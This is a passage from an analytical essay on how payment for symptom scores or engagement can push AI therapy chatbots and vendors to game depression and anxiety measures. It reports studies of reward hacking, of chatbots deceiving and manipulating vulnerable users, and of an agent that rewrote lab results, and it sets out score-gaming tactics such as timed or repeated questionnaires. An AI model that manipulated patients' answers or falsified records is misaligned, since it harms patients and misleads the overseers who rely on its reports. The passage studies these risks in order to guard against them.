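Management goals can also revive a problem a company has already fixed. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and which outside experts considered safer. Some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A goal like this can influence many smaller decisions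 about tone, reminders and features without mentioning flattery.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Whichever route the pressure takes, it acts on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the payer wants. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines each.

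Regressional failure comes from noise. The version of a chatbot with the best scores is usually better than average, but it has usually been lucky too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which both the true differences and the noise follow a bell curve:

expected true advantage = measured advantage × variance of true differences ÷ (variance of true differences + variance of noise)

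Suppose a vendor tests 20 versions and the winner beats the average by 2 points on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. If measurement noise varies as much as the true differences between versions, the winner's expected true advantage is only 1 point. Regression to the mean in patients' scores is the same effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this effect as seemingly the easiest kind of failure to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the result.

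In extremal failure, the proxy is reliable over its usual range but not beyond it. Lower blood pressure generally means fewer strokes. But if software keeps raising doses to ensure a reading below 130, some frail patients will become dizzy and fall. Data from ordinary treatment may not show this, because doctors rarely raise doses that far.

Causal failure occurs when the proxy and the goal rise together but the proxy does not cause the goal. Patients recovering in intensive care tend to have stable vital signs, so some researchers have rewarded treatment software for stability. *medR* (2026) reports that software trained this way learned to earn the reward by keeping patients safe without moving them towards discharge. The software was trained offline, on existing data, so it did not experiment on patients. The proposed remedy is to reward improvement and give nothing for staying the same.

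Adversarial failure means that someone or something manipulates the proxy, as the recruitment agent did when it rewrote the laboratory results. In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their experiments because their models weren't capable enough, but the agents that Li and colleagues tested were clearly capable of it.

Some of these failures only waste effort, while others do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) explores the difference with a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, pushing the measure up gives disappointing results but doesn't make them worse. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme real successes, a higher score among the top-scoring options tends to mean a worse result. For depression care, this suggests that the best reported scores deserve particular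 suspicion when a chatbot can influence a patient's answers more than it can influence the depression.

### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues measured this effect as optimization increased. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those comparisons. Then they optimized a language model to score well on the smaller models and tracked its scores from both the small and large models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

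One of their methods, best-of-n sampling, is simple. The language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The true score then follows the formula:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write, and it grows slowly with n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The first represents the early benefit of optimizing, and the second represents the damage that eventually overtakes it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

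| Answers to choose from (approximate) | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

A developer who could see only the reward model's score would have no reason to stop at 150. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to extremal failure, because regressional failure alone would have slowed the score's rise without reversing it.

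Larger reward models and more data improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. An ACCESS company with 1,000 patients gets at most 1,000 final results a year. Predicting a depression score is a different task from comparing written answers, so the same threshold may not apply. But a small vendor's predictor could easily be inaccurate enough to push its chatbot toward the wrong behaviour.

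This was early work on GPT-3-era models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in newer training methods that don't use a separate reward model. Correcting for the tendency towards longer answers did not eliminate it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the rise and fall as established and tries to work out how much performance is lost. That research cannot yet make accurate general predictions, so a vendor cannot look up how much optimization is safe for a new measure.

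### When users reward harmful advice

The curve describes averages, which can hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, it acted as a therapist to users who wanted to do harmful things, such as using drugs. When all of these users approved of encouragement, the chatbot began encouraging the harmful behaviour after a few rounds of training, despite its earlier safety training.

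Most real patients would presumably prefer honest advice, so the researchers then had only a minority of users reward encouragement. Even when that minority was 2%, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. In a company with 1,000 patients, 2% would be 20 people, too few to change an average score much. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this chatbot and the original.

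Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a travel-booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

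A PHQ-9 score, like a thumbs-up, comes from the patient, whom the chatbot can influence. But a thumbs-up rewards a reply that pleases someone now, whereas a depression score comes later, when bad advice may have made the patient feel worse. When Williams and colleagues tried longer conversations, of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They expect better training methods to change that. For now, their experiment is stronger evidence about satisfaction ratings and engagement than about symptom scores collected several months later.

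### Competing for sales and votes

Vendors also compete for patients and contracts. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each task, 20 simulated readers compared two competing messages and chose one. In the stronger of two training methods, the model learned from the winning messages and the readers' comments. Another AI model then checked the results for harmful content.

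| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Harmful content measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

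Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the instructions told the models to be truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which became less common. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches, for example, rose by 14%, or about one more pitch in 300. The results support the idea that competition pushes models towards deception, but not that it always does so or that the effect is usually large. The trained Llama's pitches were also more persuasive to people, who preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

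### Training that also improved care

The best evidence that training against a proxy can produce more than gaming comes from psychiatry. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to conduct a patient's first psychiatric interview. The model practised on simulated patients, and an AI rater scored each interview against a clinical checklist, with penalties for unsafe behaviour. Experts saw an improvement, which they would not have seen if the model had only learned to game its score.

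In 60 pairs of text interviews, psychiatrists played the same patient for the trained model and the original, and other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model was which. The scorers rated the trained model higher in 46 pairs. Its list of possible diagnoses was appropriate in 68% of interviews, compared with 33% for the original. In a separate automated test with 256 deliberately difficult cases, the trained model failed to escalate an emergency in 13%, compared with 31% for the original.

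The AI rater favoured the trained model more strongly than the psychiatrists did, preferring it in 55 of the same 60 pairs. Its standardized effect size was 1.48, compared with 0.71 for the psychiatrists. This difference doesn't mean that half the improvement was false, because effect size also depends on how consistent each rater's scores are. Replacing the psychiatrist actors with simulated patients inflated the gain further, from 0.21 to 0.34 on the AI rater's scale of 0 to 1. The training environment therefore showed correctly that the model had improved, but overstated by how much. It was also a poor guide to which cases had improved most, since the gains measured in simulation had almost no correlation across the 60 scenarios with those the psychiatrists saw.

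This is encouraging for outcome-based payment, but the checklist had 28 items covering diagnosis, treatment, communication and record-keeping. Raising that score without interviewing better is much harder than changing the score on one questionnaire by 5 points. The study also ended with the interview, so it couldn't show whether any patient would have recovered.

### What might limit the drift

None of these studies tested the effect of payment directly by following a vendor's software from before an outcome contract to after it. The experiments mostly used simulated users, and OpenAI was not being paid for health results. The studies show that AI systems respond to targets in these ways. It is still an inference that payment contracts will cause the same behaviour in health care, though a reasonable one given how much money can depend on the score.

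A vendor could reply that health care, unlike social media, has clinical rules, regulators and a reputation to protect, and that each of these should stop a chatbot's behaviour from drifting far.

Clinical rules probably help most when the software cannot break them. The recruitment agent was instructed to invite only patients who met the criteria, but it also had permission to edit their records. Removing that permission would have been more reliable than adding another instruction. Rules are weaker against omissions. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that a filter can block a dangerous prescription, but not a model's failure to ask a question that would have revealed a crisis. The booking experiment also showed that forbidding one trick can encourage a less obvious one.

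Regulation is strongest where regulators have a record to inspect. The CMS safeguards should make crude falsification risky, but they don't cover what a chatbot tells patients before they take the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. ACCESS is also too new for anyone to know how well its audits work.

Reputational pressure worked quickly on OpenAI because the flattery was absurd, and many users noticed it at once and complained in public. OpenAI then went back to its March version, which was less obviously flattering. That version remained the default, although the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered it too sycophantic. A patient whose chatbot has gently coaxed a better score out of them may have nothing to complain about, and may like the product. In ACCESS, companies will also be judged in the public directory by their patients' measured outcomes, so a company that games its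 scores could gain a better reputation as well as more money.

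## Symptom scores: how a depression score can fall when the patient is no better

Suppose a patient joins a depression programme with a PHQ-9 score of 15 and finishes with a score of 10, which meets the ACCESS target for depression. The treatment may have worked. But many people with depression recover without treatment, and this patient may be one of them. They may have enrolled during an unusually bad fortnight, or filled in the final form after an unusually good one. It is also possible that their mood is the same as before and they now answer the questions differently. The total is a sum:

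observed fall = effect of treatment + recovery that would have happened anyway + random error + change in how the patient answers

Any of these terms can be negative, so a score can also hide a real improvement. The ACCESS formula pays for the total.

### Recovery without treatment

Whiteford, Harris and colleagues combined 19 studies of people with untreated depression (*Estimating remission from untreated major depression*, 2012). They counted remission as no longer having the diagnosis or scoring below the threshold on a standard symptom measure. For adults found through primary care, they estimated that 23% remit within three months, 32% within six months and 53% within a year. The six-month and one-year figures are the relevant ones here, because an ACCESS company can file a depression patient's final score between about six and fourteen months after enrolment.

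These remission rates may be too high for Medicare patients. Older adults were less likely to remit than younger ones, and people on waiting lists for treatment were also less likely to remit. Whiteford and colleagues also warn that their samples probably contained too many mild and moderate cases. *What is the short-term remission rate for people with untreated depression?*, a 2022 review of 16 trials, covered only people on waiting lists and found that 12.5% remitted within 4 to 12 weeks.

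Remission is harder to achieve than a 5-point fall, so more untreated patients could meet the ACCESS depression target than would remit.

Medicare will have billing records for the ACCESS control group, but companies submit questionnaires only for the patients they enrol. To compare depression scores, CMS would itself have to survey the control group.

### Random error

People who fill in the PHQ-9 twice within a short time get somewhat different scores. *Charting the course of depression care* (Ajele and Idemudia, 2025) pooled eight studies with 1,208 participants and found an average correlation of 0.82 between the two scores, though results varied a lot between studies. *The reliability and validity of PHQ-9 in patients with major depressive disorder* found a correlation of 0.74 over two weeks among 54 patients.

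A standard formula turns the correlation into a typical error in points:

typical error = spread of scores × √(1 − correlation)

Depression scores had a standard deviation of 5.8 points among the patients who entered PANDA, a British trial of the antidepressant sertraline. With a correlation of 0.82, the typical error is 5.8 × √(1 − 0.82), or about 2.5 points.

The same trial provides another estimate of the error in a single PHQ-9 score. At each visit, patients said whether they felt better, worse or about the same as last time. Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, report that among those who felt about the same, changes in PHQ-9 scores had a standard deviation of 3.2 to 3.6 points. Each change includes the errors of two scores, so dividing by √2 gives the error in one, about 2.3 to 2.6 points. Some of this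 error is probably real change in mood that the patients didn't think worth mentioning.

If each reading has an error of 2.5 points, a patient whose depression stays the same has about a 10% chance of appearing to improve by 5 points or more. *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services* reports that England's public talking-therapy service counts an improvement as reliable only if the score falls by at least 6 points. With that threshold, the same patient has about a 6% chance of appearing to improve.

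Both percentages apply to patients chosen without regard to their first score. In a programme that admits people because they scored 10 or more, regression to the mean will produce more false improvements.

### Whether patients notice a 5-point fall

A fall can also be genuine but too small to matter to the patient. Bauer-Staeb and colleagues combined data on 1,122 patients from PANDA and a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy, and worked out how far a score had to drop before a patient had an even chance of saying they felt better. The average was 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7, both below the ACCESS targets of 5 and 4.

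The average conceals a steep rise with severity:

| Starting PHQ-9 score | Fall needed for an even chance of feeling better |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 |
| 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 8 |
| 24 | 11 |

The 5-point target is therefore about right for someone who starts at 15, but too easy for someone who starts at 24. A patient whose score falls from 24 to 19 counts as a success on depression, but has less than a one-in-four chance of reporting that they feel better. The anxiety target has the same weakness. A patient who starts at 15 on the GAD-7 needs a drop of 7 points for an even chance of feeling better, but the ACCESS target is only 4.

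These thresholds are rough, and on the PHQ-9 they disagreed with the patient's own judgment 28% of the time. In *How much change is enough?*, Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) assessed 400 British primary care patients four times, two weeks apart. They found that a fall of only about 1.7 points separated moderately ill patients who felt better from those who felt the same. Scores also fell among the patients who felt the same, but by less.

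CMS still has some reason to use a fixed number of points. If the target rose with severity, the sickest patients would be the hardest to treat successfully, and companies might avoid them. CMS describes its targets as minimum improvements, distinct from the patient's ultimate clinical goal. Such targets are a reasonable way to treat companies fairly, but they make a company's success rate a poor estimate of how many patients feel better.

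### Choosing among several readings

Random error becomes much more valuable to a company that can measure repeatedly. Take a patient whose true score stays at 12 all year, with readings that vary around it with a standard deviation of 2.5. A single reading will come out below 10 (that is, at 9 or less) about 16% of the time. If the patient fills in the questionnaire six times and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one reading is below 10 is:

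1 − 0.84⁶ ≈ 65%

ACCESS requires a 5-point fall from patients who start at 10 or more, so the chance of a false success depends on the baseline reading. The table shows that chance for the same patient, whose true score stays at 12. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in any two readings.

| Baseline reading | Final score needed | One reading | Best of six, independent | Best of six, correlated |
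|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 or less | 4% | 20% | 14% |
| 14 | 9 or less | 16% | 65% | 45% |
| 15 | 10 or less | 27% | 85% | 63% |

Good and bad spells tend to last, so a patient's readings are correlated, which reduces the advantage. If a patient is having a good month, a second reading that month adds little information. With a correlation of 0.8, the 65% in the middle row would drop to about 32%, still twice the chance from a single reading. The PHQ-9 asks about the last two weeks, so readings a month apart should be closer to independent than readings a few days apart.

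The rules do not appear to forbid this. CMS's data collection requirements make companies record when and how they collected each score, but do not limit how often companies may ask patients to complete the questionnaire. The requirements also do not call for an average, as they do for blood pressure. Averaging three independent PHQ-9 scores would cut the typical error from 2.5 points to about 1.4.

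The 15-day limit on the age of a score stops a company from collecting scores all year and then submitting the lowest. But the company can get the same chance of success by giving the questionnaire every month during the eight-month filing window and submitting the first score that qualifies. Each questionnaire also has its own 15-day limit, so the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores can come from different days.

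A company could also choose among several baseline readings, because it has 60 days to submit one. On average, the highest of three independent readings is 2.1 points above the true score, and the lowest of six is 3.2 points below it. Submitting the first as the baseline and the second as the later score would show an average improvement of 5.3 points, more than the target, in a patient who has not changed. The 15-day limit stops a company from choosing quite this freely at the start. The company would also have to meet the anxiety target, and CMS looks for suspicious patterns in the data.

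Asking patients about their symptoms often is good practice because a therapist who sees a score rising can change the treatment, so it would be hard to prove bad intent from frequent measurement alone. In *Patient-Provider Matching, Engagement, and Outcomes of a Digital Mental Health Treatment Platform* (2026), patients filled in the questionnaires at the start, and then before every third visit or whenever the provider chose. The study compared the first score with the last and counted 5-point falls among people who started at 10 or more. Providers could therefore have timed the questionnaires to make their results look better, though nothing suggests that they did.

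### How patients answer

People often report more symptoms the first time a researcher asks than they do later, for no apparent reason. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (2026) calls this initial elevation and describes small to medium effects on negative moods across four studies, though it also cites some contrary evidence. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* found differences in reported symptoms such as pain and fatigue between the first day of a diary study and a week later. Most of this research uses daily diaries, so the size of the effect on a quarterly PHQ-9 is uncertain. If it occurs there, it will lower scores after the baseline for every company, including those whose treatment does nothing.

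Two studies of the PHQ differ on whether the first score is comparable with later ones. In *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire in a German sample*, the questionnaire worked consistently from month 2 to month 12, but not when the researchers included the baseline. *Factor structure and measurement invariance across various demographic groups and over time* found that it worked consistently among Spanish primary care patients between the start of treatment and three months later.

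Treatment can also change what an answer means. A patient who has spent six months in therapy may use "nearly every day" differently from someone who is just starting. Psychologists call this recalibration, and it doesn't always favour the company. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes one study of adolescents in which recalibration made patients look less depressed after treatment than they really were, and two studies in which it made patients look more depressed. One of those two compared antidepressants with psychotherapy in 155 patients, and the effect was stronger in the psychotherapy group, possibly because therapy teaches people to notice their symptoms.

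A questionnaire can miss real improvement for other reasons. *Development and validation of the Maudsley Modified Patient Health Questionnaire (MM-PHQ-9)* tested a version of the PHQ-9 adapted for tracking change. The standardized change over 14 weeks was 0.41 on this version and 0.61 on a longer depression questionnaire.

Who asks the questions can also affect the answers, though not consistently. *Comparing SF-36 Scores Collected Through Web-Based Questionnaire Self-completions and Telephone Interviews* found that people reported a better quality of life to a telephone interviewer than on a web form. A German survey, *Mode differences in a mixed-mode health interview survey among adults*, found no significant difference in depression on an eight-question version of the PHQ after adjusting for differences between the people who used each method. But people on the telephone were more likely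 to say they "never" felt depressed. *Socially desirable responding in geriatric outpatients with and without mild cognitive impairment* suggests that older patients may give more flattering answers when questions are read aloud to them, but also cites several studies that found no difference.

CMS lets companies collect questionnaires on the web first and then by telephone or on paper. A company could therefore collect the baseline score on a web form and the final score in a friendly phone call. The company would have to record the change of method, but the score would still count.

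### What a chatbot could influence

An ordinary clinic sees a patient occasionally and hands over a form. A chatbot may talk to the same patient every day for months before the form appears. It can't alter the official questions, but it still has several ways to affect the answers:

- **Timing.** The chatbot can infer from daily messages how the patient has been feeling, and send the questionnaire after two good weeks. This could happen without any plan to raise scores. If patients are more likely to complete forms when they feel well, software tuned for completion rates will learn to ask them then.
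- **The conversation just before.** Recalling pleasant events is a normal exercise in therapy for depression. Ten minutes before the PHQ-9, it may also make the good days of the last fortnight easier to remember than the bad ones.
- **The meaning of symptoms.** Therapists often help patients to reinterpret tiredness, poor sleep or a lack of appetite. In an older person these may well come from a physical illness, so the new interpretation could be correct. It could also teach someone to stop reporting a symptom of depression.
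- **The response to each score.** A chatbot might congratulate patients when their scores fall, and follow a high score with safety questions and extra exercises. Patients would soon learn which answers lead to a pleasant conversation and which ones lead to more work.

In *Monitoring depression with the PHQ-9 in primary care* (2026), patients found it reassuring and rewarding to see their scores change. But in *Process evaluation of a stepped-care program to prevent depression in primary care*, four patients thought their scores did not reflect changes in their mood. One recalled being told that the score had improved, and said, "It did not feel like it had improved." Most of the nurses in that programme also distrusted the PHQ-9 as a measure of change and wanted to combine it with clinical judgement.

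This evidence comes from human clinicians, so it shows that the opportunity exists but not how much a chatbot could gain from it. There is also some evidence that typing to a chat partner doesn't invite flattering answers. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* found nearly identical levels of socially desirable responding across five kinds of online interview. But these were research interviews, and the finding may not apply to a chatbot that has built a relationship with someone by encouraging them for six months.

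The distinction between treatment and coaching is sometimes unclear. Depression involves harsh judgements about oneself, so a patient who has learned to judge themselves more kindly has really improved. One practical test is whether the change also appears outside the questionnaire, for example in how the person sleeps, works or spends time with others, or in an assessment by someone the company does not employ.

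### The question about suicide

The PHQ-9's question about thoughts of death or self-harm counts towards the total like the other eight. If a patient changes their answer from "more than half the days" to "not at all", the score falls by 2 points, which is 40% of the improvement that ACCESS requires. This may be the most important improvement on the form, or the patient may have decided to stop telling anyone about these thoughts.

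Patients may hide suicidal thoughts because they fear worrying their family, prompting a call to the emergency services or losing a service they like. The last fear is realistic in ACCESS, because CMS excludes people with suicidal ideation from the behavioural health track. A company can remove a patient who becomes clinically ineligible during the year if it supplies a diagnosis code and an explanation, according to CMS's *Application Programming Interface (API) Implementation and Data Submission Technical Office Hour* (2026).

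The exclusion makes sense for safety, because a cheap, mostly automated service is a poor place to treat someone in danger. But people who become ineligible also drop out of the company's success rate. The company benefits if a patient's suicidal thoughts no longer appear on the form, and it may also benefit if it reports those thoughts and removes a patient who was likely to count as a failure. A company that keeps working with a suicidal patient while finding them better care gets no credit for it.

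Asking patients less often would be the wrong response. *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)* found that repeated questions about suicidal thoughts did not make those thoughts more frequent or intense. Participants' scores on a separate suicidal ideation questionnaire fell from 16.4 to 15.1. A drop that small could reflect real relief, regression to the mean or greater reluctance to disclose, and no one can tell which from the score alone.

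### What trials of AI therapy show

A randomized trial can remove much of this uncertainty. If chance decides who gets the chatbot, natural recovery, regression to the mean and initial elevation should lower scores by similar amounts in both groups, so these effects cancel out when the groups are compared.

The best-known trial of a generative AI therapist is of Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. These were the average falls in PHQ-9 scores among participants with depression:

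| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

The paper reports standardized effect sizes of about 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, which researchers usually call large. This is evidence for AI therapy, and a difference of nearly 4 points would be worth having at close to the price of software.

The waiting-list column matters just as much for payment. People who received nothing improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks, more than half as much as the Therabot group. The changes had a standard deviation of about 6 points in both groups. If they followed a bell curve, roughly 45% of the waiting list would have improved by at least 5 points, compared with about 70% of the Therabot users. On depression alone, a company with a 45% success rate in ACCESS would earn 90% of its full payment. (Medicare patients are older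 than the people in this trial and also have to meet the anxiety target, so the real figure for untreated patients may well be lower.)

A waiting list is also a weak comparison. People on one know they aren't being treated yet, and some may put off other attempts to get better until their turn comes. Whiteford and colleagues found that waiting-list groups remit less often than primary care patients, which fits this explanation, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. If waiting does slow recovery, it makes the treatment look better than it is.

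A comparison with a waiting list also cannot separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of attention, or from changes in how people answer. Therabot's users knew they had received treatment, and they reported their own symptoms. Any tendency to answer more favorably because the chatbot was friendly would affect only their scores, not those of the waiting-list group.

An earlier trial used a somewhat stronger control. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, gave 70 young adults either Woebot, a scripted chatbot, or an e-book about depression. After two weeks the effect on the PHQ-9 was 0.44, about half the size of Therabot's. The two trials also differed in product, participants and length of treatment, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the control group. A more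 informative trial would compare a therapy chatbot with an equally engaging chatbot that did not deliver therapy. Interviewers who didn't know which chatbot each patient had used would assess the results.

Trials also take place before anyone is paid for the scores. In the trial by Heinz and colleagues, staff monitored the conversations for safety, and the chatbot's developers had no reimbursement threshold to reach. A good result in those conditions shows that the product can help people, but a 5-point fall may mean something different after a company has spent two years tuning the product to produce one.

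### England's experience with recovery targets

NHS Talking Therapies, England's national service for depression and anxiety, has used these questionnaires since 2008. The service, formerly called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT), offers treatment through human therapists, guided self-help and online programmes. Patients normally fill in the PHQ-9 and an anxiety questionnaire at every session.

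The service counts patients as recovered if they start with a score of at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or at least 8 on the GAD-7 and finish below both thresholds. Some anxiety disorders use a different questionnaire. The long-standing national target is for half of the patients who complete treatment to recover.

This rule has almost the opposite flaw to the one in ACCESS. It can count someone who goes from 10 to 9 on the PHQ-9 as recovered, but not someone who goes from 25 to 11. The service therefore also reports reliable recovery, which requires the patient to cross the thresholds and to improve by at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7. Bauer-Staeb and colleagues estimate that patients who improve by that much have a 50% to 75% chance of saying they feel better. In 2024 NHS England set targets of 48% for reliable recovery and 67% for reliable improvement.

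The most severe criticism is that the recoveries disappear when someone else assesses the patients. For *Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) – The Need for Radical Reform*, Scott (2018) interviewed 90 people who had used the service, using a standard diagnostic interview instead of the questionnaires. Only 9.2% had recovered, meaning that they no longer had their diagnosis. But Scott was assessing these people as an expert witness in their personal injury claims. They are unlikely to be typical patients, and someone seeking compensation has a reason to emphasize symptoms that persist. The figure is too weak to use as an estimate of the true recovery rate, but it is a good reason to repeat the interviews with a random sample.

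Critics also object to whom the service counts. Recovery rates cover only people who attend at least two treatment sessions, so those who drop out after the first are left out. ACCESS is stricter because it counts patients who quit as failures. Timing is also a problem, because the service uses the last recorded score and therapists have some say in which session is the last. Ending treatment soon after a patient crosses the threshold is sensible if the patient has recovered, but it will also count as recovered some patients who have only had a good two weeks.

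Defenders reply that the service is unusually open about its results. Clark (2018), a psychologist who helped create it, argues in *Realizing the Mass Public Benefit of Evidence-Based Psychological Therapies* that asking patients about their symptoms at every session gives the service before-and-after scores for nearly all the patients it treats. When services asked only at the beginning and end, they lost the final scores of many patients, who tended to have done worse than the rest. Measuring at every session removed this source of inflated results, but it also creates an opportunity to choose which score to count. Fixing that choice in advance would remove the opportunity while keeping the more complete data.

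The size of the improvements is also evidence in the service's favour. Wakefield, Kellett and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) in the United Kingdom*, pooled ten years of studies and found standardized improvements of 0.87 in depression, 0.88 in anxiety and 0.55 in everyday functioning. These are before-and-after comparisons, so they include natural recovery and regression to the mean. Still, it would be difficult to attribute all of the improvement to coaching, because functioning improved too and the recovery target was not based on it. The smaller gain in functioning could mean that part of the fall in symptom scores did not reflect real improvement, but it could equally mean that people take longer to rebuild their working and social lives than to feel less depressed.

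## Engagement: paying for use of the product

Some large sellers of digital care to US employers now base their fees on how much people use the product rather than on symptom scores.

### What makes a member billable

Omada Health's programmes for diabetes, high blood pressure and weight combine human coaches with AI tools. According to the company's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files for investors, its newer contracts let it bill for a member each month if the member has been active recently enough, which in most cases means three activities in the previous three or six months. Logging in, sending a coach a message and recording a weight each count as an activity.

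If a member logs in three times in January and then stops, the employer could still be paying for that member in early summer under a six-month window. Six log-ins a year, in two clusters six months apart, could keep a member billable all year. Most billed members presumably do much more than that, but the employer would be billed the same amount if they didn't. Omada reports that more than 55% of members in their twelfth month used the product at least once that month, so up to 45% did not.

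Omada's older contracts could tie the monthly fee to outcomes or milestones, so the company has been moving from payment for results towards payment for activity, while Medicare moves the other way. Omada may still have to repay part of its fees if it misses targets for engagement, clinical outcomes or savings.

Hinge Health treats joint and muscle pain with exercises that software supervises through a phone camera. It estimates that this takes 97% fewer staff hours than conventional physical therapy. According to Hinge Health's *Form 10-K* (2026), clients pay only for members who engage. Some clients owe a full year's subscription once a member has enrolled and performed one billable activity. Others pay an annual platform fee for each member plus a fee for each completed session. According to MarketBeat's report on an earnings call, this second kind of contract covered about half of the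 people eligible for Hinge by the end of 2025.

A completed exercise session is a much better measure than a log-in, because the exercises are the treatment. Hinge also guarantees some clients a level of engagement, member-reported outcomes or return on investment, and says it has paid out an immaterial amount on these guarantees. Either the product performs well or the thresholds are easy to meet, and an employer would have to look at the thresholds to know which.

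Charging by use does protect employers from paying for workers who never open the app. Hinge had about 783,000 members in 2025, roughly 4% of the average of 20 million people who could have joined, so an employer that paid a flat fee for every eligible worker would be paying mostly for nonusers.

### Medicare's codes for digital therapy

Outside ACCESS, Medicare pays for some mental health software through ordinary billing codes. A clinician buys the software, which must have FDA authorization, and supplies it to a patient as part of a treatment plan. Code G0552 pays the clinician once per course of treatment for supplying the software and showing the patient how to use it. Codes G0553 and G0554 pay for the time clinicians spend each month reviewing the patient's use of the software and discussing that use with them. CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* (2025) extends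 all three codes to software for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from January 2026. CMS was also considering comments on separate payment for other digital tools used in mental health treatment, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

The payment per course is the same whether the patient finishes the programme or opens it once. That gives nobody a reason to prolong use, but Medicare can pay for software the patient never opens. The monthly codes do give clinicians a reason to prolong use, because a clinician can bill them only while the patient is still using the product.

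### The sixteenth day

Medicare's codes for remote monitoring are a clearer case of payment by use. A patient takes home a connected device, such as a blood pressure cuff, and the practice bills a monthly fee for supplying it. For years the practice could bill only if the device transmitted readings on at least 16 days out of 30. A practice lost the whole fee if a patient stopped at 15 days, so it had a good reason to phone a patient who was one day short, whatever the readings showed.

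The threshold had little to do with medical need. A patient starting a new drug might need a week of readings, and one whose blood pressure has been steady for a year might need fewer. From January 2026, a new code pays for 2 to 15 days of data in a 30-day period (Medical Economics, 2025). Another new code pays for 10 to 19 minutes of staff time a month. The old minimum was 20 minutes.

The new rule is fairer to patients who need only a few readings, but it lowers the threshold for payment rather than removing it. VivoCare Solutions' *2026 Remote Patient Monitoring CPT Codes*, a vendor's guide, lists the device fee at about $47 for either range of days and the shorter block of staff time at about $26. Two days of readings and ten minutes of work would bring in about $73 a month, or $876 a year. ACCESS pays at most $360 for a first year of treating high blood pressure, and half of that depends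 on results.

ChronicCareIQ, another vendor, advertises a "100% increase in the ability to bill devices" between December 2025 and January 2026. If this marketing claim is accurate, about as many patients had been sending 2 to 15 days of readings as had been sending 16 or more. In January, practices could bill for the patients with fewer than 16 days without monitoring anyone more closely than in December.

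### Readings that nobody acts on

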